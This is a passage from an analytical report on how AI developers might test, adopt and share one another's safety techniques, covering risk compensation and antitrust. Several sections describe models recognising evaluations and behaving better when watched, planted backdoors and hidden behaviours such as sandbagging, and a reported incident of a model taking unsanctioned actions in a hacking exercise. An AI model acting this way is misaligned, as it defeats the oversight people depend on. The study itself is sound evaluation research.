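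Giving free computing to a developer that has not adopted a safeguard could turn it from a distant follower into a close rival. Giving it the finished safeguard is better, although that too may let it spend more of its budget on performance.

### Two models from 2026

In the older models, each developer chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold advances at speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, the risk in the simplest version is a constant λ per unit of time. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

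The firms can't sustain a safe pace if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium. If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.6, the firms may keep to the safe pace and face no risk. A technique that halves λ to 0.3 leaves racing as the only equilibrium, so firms that had kept to the safe pace would see their risk rise from zero to 0.3. But a technique that speeds up safety research, raising *g* to 0.8, lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so racing is no longer an equilibrium when λ is 0.6.

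In this model, faster safety progress therefore favours restraint, but making recklessness less dangerous undermines it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms hide their internal models, because a firm can then build a longer lead before its rival notices.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an illustrative estimate of how much added safety labs would trade for speed. In the starting scenario, three labs use half their computing to make models more capable, get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, that chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing for capability research to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried,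 faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The 75% comes from a scenario rather than a measurement, so these results are best read as an example of labs partly offsetting added safety.

### Signs to watch for

To estimate compensation in a real case, we need three figures: the risk before the technique, the risk with the technique if nothing else changed, and the actual risk afterwards. In the table for a single developer, the technique would cut the risk from 33.3% to 16.7% if the speed stayed at 10. The developer speeds up to 12, so the risk falls only to 24%, and the extra speed cancels 44% of the possible reduction.

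Outsiders rarely have such figures, but they can record a developer's plans before a safeguard arrives and compare them with what it does afterwards. The clearest sign is a looser release threshold. The developer may also shorten its tests, release its next model earlier than planned, or give agents access to systems it had kept closed to them. It may cut its own safety research because outsiders now supply some, a response economists call crowding out. This reduces protection even if the developer goes no faster.

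None of these changes proves that the safety gain has been lost, because a company with a much better filter may reasonably relax another precaution that the filter has made redundant. To find out, one can ask the company for its estimates of total risk under the old rule without the safeguard and under the new rule with it. If the two are equal, the company has traded the whole gain for speed.

Incident counts can also mislead, because a safeguard that cuts accidents per task by 90% leaves the total unchanged if agents do ten times as many tasks. Trading added safety for speed also takes time, so a check one month after adoption may show an improvement that disappears with the next model.

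### Pairing the technique with a limit

A fixed risk limit prevents the developer from using the whole gain from a safety technique to go faster. The single developer in the earlier example has a speed of 10 and a risk of 33.3%. Suppose a regulator allows only half that risk, 16.7%. Without the technique, the developer would have to slow to 7.1, and its average value would drop from 6.67 to 5.89, which would give it a reason to fight the limit. With the technique, it can meet the limit at its old speed, and its average value rises to 8.33. If it had the technique but no limit, its risk would stay at 33.3%.

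The limit has to be strict enough to change what the developer does, and someone has to keep tightening it as safety techniques improve. If a second technique doubled *S* again, the developer could raise its speed back to 14.1 and keep the risk at 16.7%. A cap on speed would put the second technique's whole benefit into safety and cut the risk to 8.3%, but it would also stop the developer from going faster once that had become safe.

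The period a risk limit covers also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that includes a monthly risk ceiling. A risk of 1% a month adds up to 17% over 18 months and 50% over 69 months, which is how long the dangerous period lasts when Gan's three labs follow a common rule. A monthly ceiling therefore needs to be paired with a limit on total risk, or slower development could add more risk than it removes.

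In a race, the speed limit must also bind every developer. If only one of the three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three did. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord can lower risk by increasing safety work, but each lab still gains as much from going faster.

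A risk limit also makes a developer's beliefs about a technique matter more. A developer that believed a useless technique had halved its risk would continue at a speed of 10, thinking it met the 16.7% limit, while its true risk was still 33.3%.

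## How to test another developer's claimed safety breakthrough

Before a developer adopts a rival's method, it needs to know whether the method works at all and whether it works on the developer's own models. The smallpox campaign checked its vaccine by sending batches to outside laboratories. A safety technique is harder to test because the discoverer is usually a competitor that keeps part of the method secret, and because the model may detect the test.

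The procedure has six steps, roughly in order of cost.

| Step | What success rules out |
|---|---|
| Write the claim as a measurable prediction | The claim is too vague to be wrong |
| Learn what the discoverer disclosed | The result depends on something nobody mentioned |
| Reproduce the result on the discoverer's model | The result was a mistake or a lucky run |
| Repeat it on one's own model | The method works only on the model it was designed for |
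| Test it outside the original conditions | The model learned to pass the original test and little else |
| Have hostile testers attack it | The method works only while nobody tries to defeat it |

### Turning the claim into a prediction

Suppose a developer announces that a new training method makes its AI agents stay within their instructions. A tester can't check this claim without knowing which agents and tasks it covers and how often the agents are supposed to comply. A testable version would be that, on tasks with internet access, agents with the new training take an unauthorised action in under 2% of runs, compared with 20% for the same model without the training, and complete at least 95% as many tasks as that model. The last condition matters because an agent could avoid unauthorised actions by doing nothing. The developer and the tester should agree on the prediction before the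 test, so that neither can pick a more flattering measure afterwards.

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already present safety claims in a format called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for the argument, and a scope that says when the argument holds. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In the paper's example, the scope allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. After that, the developer has to write a new case.

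The objective in the same example is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. No test can confirm this directly, because someone would have to watch the system for about 30 million years without seeing such an event. The developer has to argue from smaller claims that can be tested. Critics say safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because they are very difficult to write adequately or review effectively.

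Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects everything a model does. A tester can attack each claim separately, but still has to settle what probability "very unlikely" stands for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers AI companies' current claims about loss of control far too imprecise to verify or disprove. On that view, it is too early to talk about auditing them, and outsiders should first help produce much more evidence.

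### What the discoverer has disclosed

The tester next lists what the discoverer has published and what is missing. The list should cover the training data and settings, the exact test questions, the comparison model, any runs the discoverer threw away, and how many versions of the technique it tried. If the discoverer tried 20 useless versions, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there was a 64% chance that at least one would look good and be announced.

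According to Cotra, competitors learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies read one another's papers and risk reports closely, but these seldom give enough detail for a rival to replicate a method on its own systems. Outside investigators also leave out details. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and their developers, reported on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code.

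### Reproducing the result on two models

Reproducing the result on the discoverer's model first makes a later failure on the adopter's own model easier to explain. Without that step, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong, the technique doesn't suit the new model, or the adopter implemented it badly. A successful reproduction rules out the first explanation.

The reproduction should compare the model that uses the technique with the same model without it, and with the same model after an equal amount of ordinary extra training, since any further training can change how a model behaves. A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable, for instance because it understands the questions better, so the tester should check that an equally capable model without the technique scores worse.

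Many safety techniques read or change a model's internal activity, and a discoverer will rarely let a competitor do that to its best model. As a substitute, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" model within three months of releasing a large one. The analog would be made with the same data and be 0.5% to 5% of the size. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759. Outsiders could then reproduce a safety result on the analog, and the developer could confirm it on the large model.

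The proposal depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues rely partly on an experiment led by their co-author Oozeer. The researchers planted a back door in a half-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger made it misbehave, and found an adjustment to its internal activity that almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour. They then translated the adjustment for two larger models, one from a different family. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of what an adjustment made specially for that model achieved. Across seven kinds of behaviour, translated adjustments usually performed within 5–10% of the specially made ones.

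This is good evidence that a method can transfer between unrelated models, but weak evidence about frontier models, because the larger models tested had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the researchers knew exactly which flaw they had planted. A small model may also lack the ability that makes a large one dangerous. For example, a model that can't recognise a test can't be used to check whether a technique still works on one that can. An analog can therefore expose a mistaken claim with little compute, but the adopter still has to repeat the test on its own full-size model.

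### When the model recognises the test

The tester varies the tasks, tools, users or language to check whether the benefit remains outside the original conditions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tests models on requests with matched content in English and five Indic languages, so a difference in behaviour should come from the language. New conditions matter because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made its models safer or has only taught them to game the company's benchmarks.

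Testers find it especially hard to vary whether the model thinks it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, separates two ways of measuring this evaluation awareness. The unprompted measure is how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers, and the prompted measure is how well it can tell test records from records of real use when asked. Some awareness may be unavoidable, because many dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is yet likely to give to an AI, and a well-informed model given such a task can reasonably suspect a test.

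An incident at the institute shows how this confuses the results. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Any competitor trying to settle that question would have far less access than either organisation.

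By December the problem was worse. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Discarding those cases wouldn't solve this. If 300 trials produced the same rate, only 12 would remain, and even if the model behaved perfectly in all 12, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 12 without writing that down.

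But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Sheshadri and others found in 2025 that only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how readily they complied when they thought they were observed. Knecht and others found in 2026 that a model's remarks about being tested had a limited effect on its behaviour. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to distrust a good result, but it doesn't show that the result is false.

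Testers can at least choose tests that are harder for a model to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that measures both how reliably a model spots tests and how detectable each test is. An adopter could use it to check how detectable the discoverer's test is, then retest the technique with the least detectable test available. If the benefit shrinks as the tests become harder to detect, the technique may have taught the model to behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

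### How much one passed test should change a tester's mind

Suppose a tester is 30% confident that a technique works before testing it, and that the test passes 90% of techniques that work and 20% of those that don't. Among 1,000 such techniques, 300 work and 270 of these pass, while 700 don't work and 140 of these pass. So 270 of the 410 techniques that pass actually work, and the tester's confidence in a technique that passes should rise to 66%.

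Now suppose that models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 60% of the techniques that don't work pass anyway. The test still passes 270 working techniques, but it also passes 420 that don't work, so a technique that passes has only a 39% chance of working.

| Result, starting from 30% confidence | Failing techniques pass 20% of the time | Failing techniques pass 60% of the time |
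|---|---|---|
| Passes one test | 66% | 39% |
| Passes two independent tests | 90% | 49% |
| Fails one test | 5% | 10% |

When a model recognises a test, a pass loses most of its value, but a failure remains almost as informative because a model that behaves badly even while it suspects a test has a real problem. The second row also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A model that recognised the first test will probably recognise another of the same design, so a second pass may add almost no evidence.

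These differences can decide whether a developer adopts. In the earlier worked sheet, the 2026 classifiers cost $32.6 million in the first year if every rival adopted them too. The developer expected $24 million a year from a lower chance of disaster and $16 million from cautious customers. If the customers come whether or not the technique works, the expected benefit is $31.8 million at 66% confidence, just too little to justify adoption, and $37.5 million at 90%, which is enough. Because a second test could change the decision, the developer has a reason to pay up to a few million dollars for one. The public has much less reason to wait. It valued the lower risk at $800 million a year, so even at 39% confidence adoption is worth more than $300 million to it, provided the developer doesn't treat the doubtful technique as permission to take more risk.

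### Measuring how often a test misses a flaw

The figures of 20% and 60% are invented. To get real ones, researchers plant a flaw in a model, train the model to hide it, and count how often a test finds it. In a 2025 experiment of this kind, Marks and others trained a model to conceal that it exploited flaws in the way its training scored it. Four human teams looked for this hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it.

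That experiment used one model with one hidden behaviour, and an experimenter can't use the same people again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent. The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to reveal it, which gave 56 models. The agent questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

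| What the agent could use | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that helps to make the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of standard safety tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment of the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

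The last two tools made the agent worse. Models adjusted towards honesty often reported misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. When the agent had the summaries, it relied on them and asked the model fewer questions. Tools that read the model's internal activity worked less well than the best ways of questioning it. But access to a model's internals may matter more for other flaws, since Taylor and others found in 2025 that questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

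How researchers planted the behaviour affected audit success more than most of the tools did. Audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on average when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker training against confession. They succeeded 22.2% of the time when it had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training. In the second case, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

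We can use these rates to calculate how much a clean audit should raise a tester's confidence. Suppose a discoverer says that its technique removes hidden behaviours, the tester is 30% confident that it does, and the audit passes 90% of models without hidden behaviours. (The 90% is an assumption, because every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour.) With models of the easier type, a single clean audit raises confidence to 44%, or to 74% with the best tool. With models of the harder type, it raises confidence only to 33%. Nobody knows which type a naturally misaligned frontier model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model. But the agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger auditor would presumably do better.

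One of the 14 behaviours shows why a tester should vary the users. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, so a rival that tested it only under its own name would have missed this. The agent rarely noticed the behaviour in ordinary conversation. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, many of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

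### Clean trials and hostile testers

A tester who sees no failures at all may conclude that there are none to find. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%. If customers give the model a million tasks of this kind a day, that would allow 10,000 failures a day. Bringing the limit down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

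A smaller test can still show that a technique helps. Suppose someone applied a new technique to Mythos 5 and repeated AISI's exercise 43 times without an unsanctioned action. If the technique did nothing and the rate stayed at nine in 43, the chance of a clean record would be about one in 24,000. The test would show beyond reasonable doubt that the technique helped in that exercise, but the remaining failure rate could still be almost 7%.

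The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A test with 300 questions may consist of ten scenarios, each reworded 30 times. If a model's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the tester has only ten trials, and finding no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Writing new scenarios is usually better than rewording old ones.

Results from random test questions don't apply once somebody is trying to cause a failure. If one wording in a million defeats a safeguard, an attacker only has to find it and can then reuse it. The final step is therefore to pay skilled people to try to defeat the technique, tell them how it works, and let them report what they find. The British government acknowledged in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass. A tester should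 therefore expect hostile testing to show how much effort an attack takes. The tester should also ask the discoverer how many hours its own testers spent, as well as what they found, because a failure to break the technique is much stronger evidence after a thousand hours than after an afternoon.

### What outsiders could establish in late 2026

Few competitors will get the access that these steps require, so most will have to rely on an independent evaluator. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how far such an evaluator could get by autumn 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment had posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.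 They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

The review supports the conclusion that Anthropic's models were not yet catastrophically dangerous, but it gives a rival little reason to copy Anthropic's training in the hope of making a more capable model safe. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unredacted examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

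METR's review was light. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the reviewers ran no experiments on the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. A reader can therefore trust that the published review gives the reviewers' real opinion, but the reviewers could judge only the evidence Anthropic had chosen to write down.

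METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was allowed to say publicly that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

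The extra access still made a difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator could therefore see a developer's private data and publicly disagree with it on a specific point. But the evaluator could not show its reasons to other developers, who might have used the same evidence to test their own models. Cotra argues that readers should have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should see enough to judge its science for themselves. By that standard, the redacted study gives competitors a credible opinion but too little evidence to check it. Evaluators who work inside a developer for longer, as some began to do that autumn, may learn more, but redactions could still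 limit what they can share.

### Signals that need no secrets

A competitor can learn something from a public bounty, a prize the discoverer offers to anyone who can defeat the technique under published rules. An unclaimed bounty is informative only if skilled people had a reason to try for it. Suppose a serious attempt takes $50,000 worth of work and has a 20% chance of success. A team should attempt it only for a prize of more than $250,000, so an unclaimed prize of $20,000 may just mean that no skilled team tried. The discoverer should report how many people entered and how long they worked. It should also let winners publish at least the fact that they won. Otherwise, it could pay for their silence and keep advertising the safeguard as unbroken.

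Bounties suit safeguards against misuse, because an outsider can usually demonstrate a successful attack. They work less well for a technique that is supposed to remove hidden goals. A contestant might elicit a false confession of a hidden goal, as happened in AuditBench with models adjusted towards honesty. For these techniques, the discoverer could publish several models, some with a planted behaviour that the technique is meant to have removed, and pay whoever correctly identifies which ones still have it.

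The discoverer's own use of a technique can be more convincing than a prize, because the company has to accept any drawbacks itself. A rival can ask whether the technique runs on the discoverer's most capable model, whether it covers the agents the discoverer's staff use, and whether it stayed in use after the launch publicity ended. If the discoverer uses the technique only on a minor product, it may have found drawbacks that it hasn't published.

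A developer that uses its own safety technique shows that it finds the burden acceptable and probably that it believes the technique works. That belief can be mistaken, as it was for governments that unknowingly used weak smallpox vaccine. A company may also keep a weak safeguard because it imposes little burden and reassures customers. This evidence is strongest when the technique noticeably burdens the developer and no customer or regulator is asking for it.

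Time in public use without a major incident is also evidence that a safety technique works. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, it was confident partly because the model had already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. Millions of people try situations that no tester would think of, and at least some of those situations don't look like tests. But this evidence covers only failures that somebody would notice and report. If unauthorised purchases come to light nine times in ten, a few weeks without reports are good evidence that they are rare. But if users notice subtly sabotaged code only one time in a thousand, those weeks would look much the same whether or not the technique worked.

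## How to pass a safety technique to competitors

A developer may test a rival's safety technique and decide to adopt it, but be unable to build it because the published description leaves out something the developer needs. Sometimes the discoverer left it out on purpose, because the details of a technique can reveal commercial secrets, make models more capable or help attackers. Competing companies also have to be careful about what they agree on in private.

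### What an adopter needs

Anthropic's classifiers show how much a developer has to share for competitors to adopt a technique. The idea behind the 2026 design, a low-compute probe backed by a larger classifier, is easy to explain. To build it, an adopter also needs code, training data and the training recipe, including the settings, the order of the steps and the score at which the system blocks an answer. It can also learn from failure reports which attacks got through and which designs didn't work. Know-how is the hardest to pass on, such as an engineer's sense of whether a jump in refusals comes from bad data or a badly chosen threshold.

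The smallpox campaign faced the same problem. Everyone knew about vaccination, but many laboratories still needed materials, equipment and expert help to make good vaccine.

Before releasing its package, a discoverer can check whether it is complete by giving it to one of its own engineers who did not work on the technique and asking them to apply the technique to a different model without help. Every question the engineer has to ask shows that something is missing from the package.

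### Five ways to release a technique

| Form of release | What it carries well | What it often leaves out | What it may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea and the main results | Full data, failed attempts, know-how | The design, to everyone |
| Open code and data | A working version that anyone can test | Know-how, adjustments for the adopter's model | Exact weaknesses, dangerous material in the data |
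| Licence | Code, data and technical support | Failures that would put off a buyer | Little, if licensees keep to the terms |
| Confidential exchange | Failure reports and unfixed weaknesses | Evidence that outsiders could check | Research plans and capability insights, to direct rivals |
| Seconded staff (employees lent to another company) | Know-how, answers to unforeseen questions | A written record that others could use | Whatever the visitors and hosts learn about each other's models |

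A paper or open code reaches every developer at once, including foreign ones that the discoverer would never talk to. A company that only publishes needs no agreement with its competitors, so it largely avoids problems with competition law. A licence can oblige users to report failures, but a licence fee makes adoption more expensive. A discoverer could also combine these forms by publishing the design and code, sharing unfixed attacks in confidence, and lending an engineer to a developer that gets stuck.

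Confidential exchange needs rules about who receives what. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell only governments about their training methods and upcoming training runs. Developers would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. The paper concedes that alignment techniques are hard to classify, because describing one reveals both what a model can do and how its developer keeps it safe.

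A system that shares information only with developers that contribute some encourages companies to take part and prevents free riding. This makes sense for reports of new threats. But the same rule could deny a safety technique to a small developer that has discovered nothing, or to one that has refused to join. The discoverer wants such companies to use its technique even if they give nothing back, because its own safety depends partly on theirs. The discoverer would do better to ask them for failure reports and proof that they use the technique.

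### Reasons to hold back

A developer that discovers a safety technique may lose money by sharing it. In the earlier worked example, the only developer using the 2026 classifiers loses $12 million of profit to its rivals but earns $16 million from cautious customers. If it gives the classifiers to its rivals and they install them, it recovers the $12 million but may lose the $16 million, which would leave it $4 million worse off. The public would gain far more than $4 million from each rival's adoption, so a government could easily afford to pay the discoverer to publish.

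Some safety techniques also make models more capable, as human feedback did. Guest and colleagues worry that such work could speed up capabilities more than safeguards. They suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This could help researchers build on a discovery but does less for adoption, because the frontier developers that have to use the technique are also the ones best placed to use it to make models more capable.

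A technique that only partly works can also do harm, by making a release worthwhile for the developer while it is still too risky for society. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion, and an accident would cost the developer $5 billion and the public $45 billion. The developer will release the model once the chance of an accident is below 20%, but counting everyone's losses, the release is worthwhile only below 2%. If a borrowed technique cuts the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer releases a model it would otherwise have withheld, and the public's expected loss rises from zero to $4.5 billion. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing rules that let a regulator block such a release. Without them, a discoverer should consider carefully whether to give a partial fix to a developer restrained only by fear of an accident.

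Details can also help attackers. A list of forbidden chemistry shows which topics are dangerous, and a report of an unfixed weakness can show people how to exploit it. Software companies have long handled this by warning the makers of affected products first and publishing after a fix. AI developers can do the same with failure reports. The risk is a weaker reason to hide a technique's basic design, since a safeguard that depends on secrecy will probably fail once someone works out how it operates.

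### What rival countries can work on together

Governments have further reasons for secrecy when the other developer is in a rival country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assessed four areas of work against four risks. Cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance for sabotage. The table summarizes their reasoning.

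| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to a rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unlikely for most methods | Small if the claims are already known to both sides | Possible, for instance during data-centre inspections | A partner could hide a back door in the tools |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topics | No direct access, but countries may bend standards in their favour |
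| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Possible, but partners could see it happening | Depends on what the partners build on | A serious risk, through misuse of computing or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it | Likely in cybersecurity, unlikely for bias | Joint tests can give access to models |

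Verification can limit what rivals learn about each other because it usually confirms a claim that somebody has already made. For example, checking a company's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset reveals much less than finding out what data it used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which limits what inspectors can learn by having countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals could reduce the danger of back doors in verification tools by developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

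Shared protocols work well because they mostly record what all parties already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how a developer should respond when a model crosses a danger threshold, without showing each other their models. The agreement can also specify a result and let each developer decide how to achieve it.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about risk. The researchers did not compare benefits or rate the transfer of a particular training method or classifier, and they say their results are no reason to avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. Their analysis suggests where rival countries could begin, but a protocol that requires a safe result won't help a developer that doesn't know how to achieve it unless someone also explains a method.

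### The locks on nuclear warheads

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. Drawing on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer*, Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

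The second condition suggests why sharing can fail even when both sides want it to succeed. A more advanced lock can be harder to share than a crude one. If engineers build it deep into the warhead, they can't explain the lock without also explaining part of the warhead. The receiving country may also need visits and long technical discussions, which give both sides more chances to learn secrets. It might also suspect that the design contains a hidden flaw.

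An AI developer can ask the same two questions about its own technique. The idea of filtering weapons research out of training data probably passes both. Every country gains if fewer models can help terrorists, and a developer can explain the idea without revealing how it makes its models capable. The filter itself is harder to share if it contains a detailed list of dangerous research. A method that depends on a model's internal activity may be harder still to share, since the developer might have to reveal a good deal about the model to make the method work elsewhere.

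A lock stops people from using a weapon without permission, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to use it. Guest and colleagues raise the same problem for alignment, since a technique that makes a model reliably follow its developer's intentions increases the danger if the developer intends harm. Safeguards against misuse by customers don't stop a malicious developer either, because it can leave them out of its own copy.

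### Channels between American developers

The main permanent channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have an information-sharing agreement. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI, start-ups and smaller companies are not members. The Forum therefore does not include some of the developers that most need help with adoption.

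Antitrust law also makes some subjects hard for the Forum's members to discuss. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. He said that members had needed "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify it, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing a Bloomberg report). Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades, and said collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company did not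 need to wait for an exemption or a new law (ABC News 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Neither account describes a technique passing from one company to another, so they are evidence that the companies are in contact but not yet that they are adopting each other's techniques.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that the leading laboratories could go beyond exchanging methods and agree, with help from governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. The speed limits are much riskier under competition law than the safety standards.

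### What competition law allows

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including some agreements to restrict output. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety is hard to fit into this test, and an antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that a Supreme Court decision may prevent judges from weighing it at all.

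An agreement to delay new models therefore looks legally dangerous, while an exchange of safety methods is much easier to defend. Existing law presumably permits some sharing, according to Just Security, but company lawyers can't quickly tell researchers what is allowed. Official opinions often take months, and in late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the general guidelines that had offered some reassurance.

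A lawsuit soon showed that the fear had some basis. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that the plaintiffs accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. Although the accusation isn't about sharing a technique, a cautious lawyer may still advise researchers to avoid their counterparts at other companies.

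The most specific proposal for a legal exemption is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks. It would let companies exchange information or assistance to deal with six kinds of risk, including AI help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. It defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and personnel, so it could cover nearly everything an adopter needs.

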